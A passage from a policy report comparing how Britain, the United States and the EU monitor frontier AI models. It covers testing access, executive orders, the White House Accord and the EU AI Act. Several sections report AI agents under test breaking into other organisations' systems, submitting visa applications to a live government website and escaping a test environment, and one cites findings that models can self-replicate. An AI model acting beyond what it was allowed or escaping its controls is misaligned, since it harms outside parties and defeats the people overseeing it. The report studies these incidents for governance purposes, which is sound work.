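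Published accounts don't date the request, so it is unclear when the block began. The first model known to have missed British testing is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Anthropic did not explain its decision, and the link to the White House request is an inference, though a likely one.

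A senior US official justified the request on security grounds, saying the White House wanted to review new models and make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. The official also argued that the developers are "American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with that policy if American officials had reviewed Astra first.

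The White House had asked only for a delay, but a delay is enough to prevent a test before release if the developer launches its model as soon as the American review ends. The institute lost its early access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged might cross its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. No government outside the United States had examined the model before launch. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with British access to all three in doubt.

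The block ended within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, Narayan confirmed that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release.

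Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. When a Bloomberg reporter asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He was nonetheless "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation of models.

### The state of legislation

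The UK has no law on frontier AI. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A medical regulator, for example, would oversee AI in medicine. This approach suits a tool with one purpose but suits capability thresholds badly, because a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous before anyone puts it to a particular use, and a model deployed internally may have no point of use in Britain.

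The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers had also declined to back MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. A separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government would then learn of damage to a hospital or a water company, but not of a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

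Parliamentary committees have pressed for more. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The government had made no commitments by the deadline for its reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, had already asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

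The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as a result of Byrne's inquiry. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory access to models and no power to halt deployment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The table compares its main proposals with current practice.

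| Function | Current practice | The committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Developers share closed models if they choose | Legal access to models and mandatory reporting of incidents |
| Assessing | The institute tests, but developers judge their own thresholds | Ministers define acceptable risk, and independent experts verify safety claims |
| Deciding | Developers decide whether to train and release | The regulator can pause risky training and delay or prohibit deployment |
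| Enforcing | Nobody has specific powers over frontier models | The regulator can suspend services whose risks nobody can control |

### Whether legal powers would help

The case for legal powers rests partly on the autumn episode, which showed how quickly voluntary access can disappear. Another reason, the committee points out, is that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when public and company assessments differ. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the inquiry also heard that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

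One objection to a new law is that it might reduce the cooperation the institute already gets. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for its access to models. A company facing a legal duty may hand over only what the law requires, and legislators would struggle to anticipate work as unusual as attacking a company's internal monitors. The committee would address this by keeping the institute as a source of technical evidence and giving the powers to another body. This would help only partly, because developers would know that whatever they showed the institute could end up with the regulator.

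The institute relies on the companies' trust to get models to test, and it also recruits from them, so it has reasons to avoid offending them. With a legal right of access, it could publish an unwelcome result without risking being refused the next model.

The harder objection is that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law, as the committee acknowledges. Britain could make testing a condition of selling AI services to British customers. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, made a similar suggestion to ITPro, that transparency should be a condition of operating in the country.

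The effect of such a condition would have been uncertain in September 2026, when Anthropic would have faced a British duty to share Mythos 5.1 and an American request to withhold it. Anthropic might have complied with both by keeping the model out of Britain, but that would not have protected anyone from a cyberattack launched elsewhere. A sales condition also gives Britain no power over a model that an American company uses only internally. Google DeepMind is the main exception. It has its headquarters in London, so British powers would reach furthest there.

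## United States: a repealed reporting rule, voluntary testing and an emergency suspension

Most frontier developers are American companies, so the US government could order them to report, submit to tests or stop, which Britain mostly cannot do. But Congress has not assigned any federal agency to monitor capability thresholds. Presidents have instead relied on executive orders, which tell agencies how to use the powers they already have and which the next president can cancel.

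### The 2023 reporting rule

President Joe Biden signed the first such order in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order applied to any company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which was probably more than any existing model had used. The company had to tell the government how it trained the model, who held the weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed when testers tried to elicit dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a small specialised model might still help someone design a pathogen.

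The order also required owners to report computing clusters that could theoretically perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just under 12 days. Real training runs often achieve less than half the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. Officials would therefore have known which sites could produce a reportable model within weeks, before anyone had trained one there.

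The rule required developers to give the government their test results. It set no result that would block a model and gave no agency the power to halt training or release.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn the duty into quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He rescinded Biden's order that day, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. If Congress had written the duty into law, he would have needed Congress to repeal it.

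### Testing by agreement

Biden's administration also set up a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency whose facial recognition tests Whittlestone and Clark had cited as a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute tested some of the models jointly with its British counterpart.

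The institute continued after Biden's order was revoked, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. It focuses on demonstrable risks, such as models helping users carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. It can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and did so in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

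Like the British institute, CAISI depends on agreements that a developer can decline to renew, and NIST is not a regulator. But CAISI has easier access to secrets. Officials from American defence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories can tell it what a real weapons programme would need, which outside testers mostly have to guess. Even so, when the Trump administration chose in 2026 to set its own capability threshold, it gave the decision to an intelligence agency.

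### What the June 2026 order asks of developers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a White House ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The draft had asked developers to submit models for review up to ninety days before release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued this would slow their products, and that the final version allows up to thirty days.

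Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defending computer systems. Agencies must strengthen their own networks, for example, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse through which companies and officials find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Section 3 contains the provisions on frontier models.

That section gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and helps protect military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials. NIST's director has only an advisory role in the wider work, and the order does not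 name CAISI.

The same departments had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, have time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

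A developer can decline all of this. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model would not count as a covered frontier model because it could help a beginner make a pathogen or automate AI research. Starting with cyber makes some sense, since the NSA has its own expertise there and a test can show directly whether an attack works. But developers' own thresholds also cover biological weapons and automated research.

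Classification makes the threshold hard to check. A developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied the same standard to every company. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". If the government published its tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what the NSA considers difficult.

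The 30-day period is counted back from the date a developer gives a model to outside partners, so it never applies to a model kept for internal use. The developer may volunteer such a model during development, but nothing in the order would prompt that.

Officials also cited the order of access, government first and partners second, to justify that autumn's block on British testing. The text does not mention allied governments, so it neither required nor ruled out the block.

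The procedure ends with the assessment. Even if the NSA concluded that a model was better at attacking networks than anything it had seen, the developer could lawfully release it the next day unless another law prevented this. Section 5 leaves existing agency powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

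On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to ordinary customers. The company had limited the original Mythos to selected partners because of its cyber abilities. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access.

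Anthropic said the letter required it to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers for 18 days.

The Commerce Department's main authority over exports of civilian technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's rules, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, this can count as an export to the engineer's home country. The department can also write to a single company to say that a particular item now needs a licence. These rules explain how a trade law could affect a chatbot user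 in Ohio, though treating access to a commercial AI model this way was new. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it an escalation in the use of export controls.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality in real time, and this was the only safe way to exclude every foreigner quickly. A company can estimate a customer's location from the internet connection, but not their nationality. Mistakes risked severe penalties, since each wilful violation of the export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

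The directive also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it covered internal deployment, which the June order leaves to the developer's discretion. Read literally, it also covered the British institute's testers.

The government cited national security concerns as evidence of the danger. That phrase does not identify an ability the models had, a test that revealed it, or a level they had crossed, so it does not show where the government's limit lies. The department may have had good intelligence that it could not publish, for instance about who was trying to get access. But the directive came before the August deadline for the classified benchmarking process, the administration's own method for judging such models.

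The department that had imposed the restriction also had the power to lift it, under the president's direction. Export law contains no capability test that a model can pass to have a restriction lifted. Independent review was also weak. A company can appeal to a senior official in the same department, but the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the directive violated the Constitution, but that is a narrow ground, and 18 days is a short time for a lawsuit.

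Two of the four functions of monitoring were clearly present in June. Officials decided that access had to stop, and they could enforce the decision with legal penalties. They also had some information, since one of the models was on public sale. But the public could not see an assessment, meaning a stated threshold and evidence that the models had reached it. The June order, by contrast, sets up an assessment but attaches no decision to it.

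Within three days of launch, and without a new law, the government stopped a leading developer from selling its best model. This is strong evidence that a state can restrain frontier AI quickly.

However, the restriction was poorly matched to the danger. If Fable 5 was dangerous because it could attack computer networks, an American criminal could have used it just as a foreign one could, yet the directive did not exclude Americans. It also shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem. The directive also applied to only one developer. In the two-developer game, a developer does worst when it has to stop while its rival continues, so a company that expects such treatment has a reason to tell the government less about what its models can do.

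### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments followed by a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, it states, have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

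- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and the possibility that a model breaks into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

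The first layer applies during training, so on paper the Accord covers unreleased models. It also names biological and chemical threats, which the June order leaves out.

No government body takes part in any of this. The Accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

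The auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, not whether the company chose the right controls or set its thresholds at a sensible level. Anthropic's doubtful verdict on Mythos 5.1 and chemical or biological weapons, for example, could pass such an audit if the company had followed its own procedure. The auditor's report goes to the board, and none of the four layers includes a step for sending it to the government.

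The Accord also does not settle who may act as an auditor or what the auditor must test. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, counts a company's freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence as an advantage because it avoids licensing delays. That freedom also encourages the conflicts of interest that Stein and colleagues warned about. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's weakness a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from an accreditation rule, but her question is fair. American accounting had no good answer to it until after the Enron scandal, when Congress created a public board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them.

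The Accord may have one source of legal force, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and can act against companies that break public promises. Cato suggests that the FTC could treat the Accord as such a promise. This threat is limited because the FTC would have to show that a company broke a definite promise, and for a first deception it can usually obtain an order to stop but not a fine. Fines follow if the company then violates the order.

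Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for their promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist, and the companies will write the standards themselves.

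### A new meaning for "super intelligence"

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people in almost every intellectual task, but the order defines it as a federal statute already defines "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises the statutory definition as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This includes software that recommends films, so Sobel's British bill to ban superintelligent AI would ban such software if it used the American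 definition.

This leaves monitors without a word that used to mark a level above today's systems. An official who wanted to tell the president that a developer was approaching superintelligence would need another term, because the government's definition of "super intelligence" already covers systems the developer has sold for years.

The order has had little legal effect so far. It does not change existing statutes or regulations, and the NSA's cyber threshold does not depend on the word. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to enact. A narrower definition could restore the distinction, but the order requires the definition to reflect capabilities it attributes to "today's frontier systems", so it would describe a level that developers have already reached.

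### The force under Jay Clayton

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The force has 120 days to send the president recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

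The force adopted its charter at its first meeting in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It also asked the president's council of science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). Examining biosecurity could correct the June order's exclusive focus on cyber.

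Most of the force's practical work has concerned incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to a live government website, the force announced that developers must report such events immediately. It then put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A day later, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

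The word "must" probably had no general legal duty behind it. The task force's charter lists as an open question whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton told an interviewer on 17 October that Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. He also said that a developer is responsible if its product breaks into a website. But a police officer can rely on a law that already forbids the conduct, while the task force is still considering whether to recommend one.

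Incident reports are useful to a monitor, but they arrive late and cover only what a model has done, not what it could do. A developer also has to notice an incident before reporting it.

Choosing Michael creates another difficulty, because the Pentagon buys AI from several of the companies that would report to his process. He might hesitate to penalise a supplier, and he might also use the reports to seek the "strategic edge" that Whittlestone and Clark described.

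The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who try to exploit American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its targets are people who threaten the developers or misuse their products, so it adds little to monitoring of the developers themselves.

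### Designs for a regulator

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. A permanent regulator would need that authority, and people in Washington have several models for such a regulator.

Clayton has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples of how to manage risk. The Federal Reserve assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks, where they read internal documents, question managers and can demand changes before anything goes wrong. A similar system for AI would put government staff close to models deployed internally. The government would also have to compete with the companies that train these models to hire many people who understand frontier training.

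Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Members' fees fund it, so it can offer better salaries than a government agency. It writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them. FINRA has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join before they can deal with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI body without compulsory membership would resemble the Accord, since a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

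The comparison with finance also fails on the number of members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, few of which contribute much to its budget. A body for frontier AI might have six. If they paid equal fees, a dispute with one member would put about a sixth of the budget and staff at risk. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the fees in law, but it would be harder to prevent six companies that employ most of the specialists from shaping the rules.

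A more limited proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This would give the government information about the automation of AI research, a threshold that the NSA's cyber tests do not cover and that a developer can cross without releasing anything. Someone would still have to judge the disclosures and act on them.

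| Design | Who checks the developer | What backs it up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor that the developer chooses | Reputation, and possibly the FTC | Signed in September 2026, with first deadlines in December |
| Supervision on the Federal Reserve's model | Government examiners | Legal orders and penalties | An analogy that Clayton has drawn |
| Industry-funded body like FINRA | Private inspectors under a federal agency | Fines and expulsion, if membership is compulsory | Under debate, and would need an act of Congress |
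| Disclosure of AI's role in building models | Officials who read the disclosures | Whatever penalties Congress attached | Proposed in October 2026 |

Some developers are asking for legislation. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out five parts he thinks an AI law needs.

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for a law but did not make one likely. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to the podcast host Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators (about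 a quarter of them) would have to vote against a president who says that regulation should not stifle AI.

Wiblin therefore expects a strong standalone AI law to be very hard to pass, and has more hope for narrower bipartisan measures. He thinks whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win veto-proof majorities, though he is less sure of these than of tighter controls on chip exports to China. Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills it has to pass. Reporting rules are the most likely to pass this way, and they would restore by statute part of what Biden's order required, but the power to halt a model would remain with export officials and the president. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own reporting and audit laws.

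## European Union: an AI Office with legal powers over frontier models

The European Union, unlike Britain and the United States, has a law that puts a public body in charge of monitoring frontier models. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information about the most capable models, test them, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Commission's AI Office does this work. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

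### One model's path through the Act

Suppose a company in California plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sell access to it in Europe. Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model can be in this class without being able to help anyone make a weapon.

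Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission should hear about the model before training ends. The company can argue that its model carries no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as carrying systemic risk, based on criteria such as the number of registered users.

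Article 55 imposes four duties in general terms. The detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, but companies can choose whether to sign it.

| Subject | What Article 55 requires of every developer in the class | What the Code adds for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Methods, and conditions for bringing in outside evaluators |
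| Risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Risk tiers that the developer sets, and a report to the AI Office before release |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Security | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | A stated goal that names the kinds of attacker to keep out |

A company that refuses to sign still has the duties in the middle column, but it must find its own way to show that it meets them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

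Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only a harmonised European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists for general-purpose models. The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, so a signatory that ignores the Code risks a fine only if it also breaches Article 55.

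If the model later causes concern, the Commission can take increasingly forceful steps. In June 2026, it appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert needs a simple majority, while a third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information for the panel's work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

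The Commission can request information under Article 91 without waiting for an alert. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give the evaluators access to the model, which can include its source code.

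Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk from its model, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The cap on fines limits their deterrent effect. If a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most 1.5% of its turnover, and it may expect to gain more by releasing a model early. Losing access to European customers could cost it much more than a fine.

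### What the Commission has used so far

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies volunteered this information to the Commission before the incidents became public.

The first formal requests followed in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models how they protect their models, whether outsiders can evaluate them and how the developers monitor use after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Much of this first round was about copyright and transparency, which have little to do with capability thresholds.

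In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

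OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission's requests by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

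Four months after its powers began, the Commission is publicly known to have used only one of them on frontier models, the power to request information. It has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a restriction or a fine, despite a clear occasion to be stricter. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

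### Models that never reach the European market

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, centred on the moment a company places something on the market. A developer that uses a model only in its own offices in California has arguably not placed it on any market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected".

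The Commission rejects that claim, but its explanations vary. It told Soares that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. These statements are compatible if the duties cover the whole life of any model eventually sold in Europe, but cover an unsold model only once it affects the market there. On that reading, Europe would have no right to learn about an unsold model until something had gone wrong.

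The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if development were always exempt. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, exempts some models that a company uses purely internally, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

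The developers would have good replies. A recital can help a court interpret a law but cannot create a duty, whereas the exclusion in Article 2 is binding. That exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an agent breaking out of a simulation. Bloomberg's sources suggest a more promising argument for the Commission, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission fines either company on that basis, the EU's courts may have to decide how far the exclusion goes.

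Even if the Commission won in court, its remedies would be weak. It cannot withdraw a model that never entered the European market, though it might be able to fine the developer if it sells other models there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model that misbehaved and now uses a different one. He suggested that regulators spell out the safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

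### Who decides how much risk is too much

The Act sets no capability level at which a developer must stop. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) observes that the Code asks signatories for risk tiers based on what their models can do, but lets each company set its own. A developer that signs the Code therefore still chooses most of the standard it uses to judge its model.

Bello uses Anthropic to show how such a standard can shift. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that "under a very literal reading" a new model met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture, and in May it rewrote the threshold. The old wording may well have needed correcting, but the company that wanted to release the model decided what the correction should be.

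The AI Office could reject a developer's choice, because Article 55 requires real mitigation of systemic risk regardless of the company's own policy. The Office would then need to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable and have tests to support that decision. Qualified testers can disagree about the same model. Bello cites researchers at Fudan University in China, who found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had reached the threshold for self-replication.

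In November 2026 several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders about the Act's reliance on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. A company that falsely reported less than 10²⁵ FLOP could avoid the systemic-risk duties.

### Staff, access and political will

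Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July the EU said it was adding 38 people, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Yet a report in October put the total at around 125, so the figures may not all cover the same people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The British institute, which has no laws to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

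The AI Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. METR has a contract to help the office assess the risk of losing control of a model, one of five areas of systemic risk for which it sought outside help. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The EU may find it harder to get access to models than to hire people to test them. After the US export control orders, the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. Article 92 now gives the Commission a legal right to access, which Britain lacks, but that right could conflict with an American order to withhold a model.

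The same official said that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A developer that expects the Commission to hold back has less reason to fear a fine.

### Whether Europe can see what it needs to see

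Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters on 9 October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). She argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and cited the scientific panel's help, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The panel held a special meeting that day on loss of control, whether people can still monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

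Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Bello's argument is about models that companies do not put on the market. She cites a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, who warn that systems that automate AI research are "first used internally". Such systems could cross that threshold without outsiders knowing.

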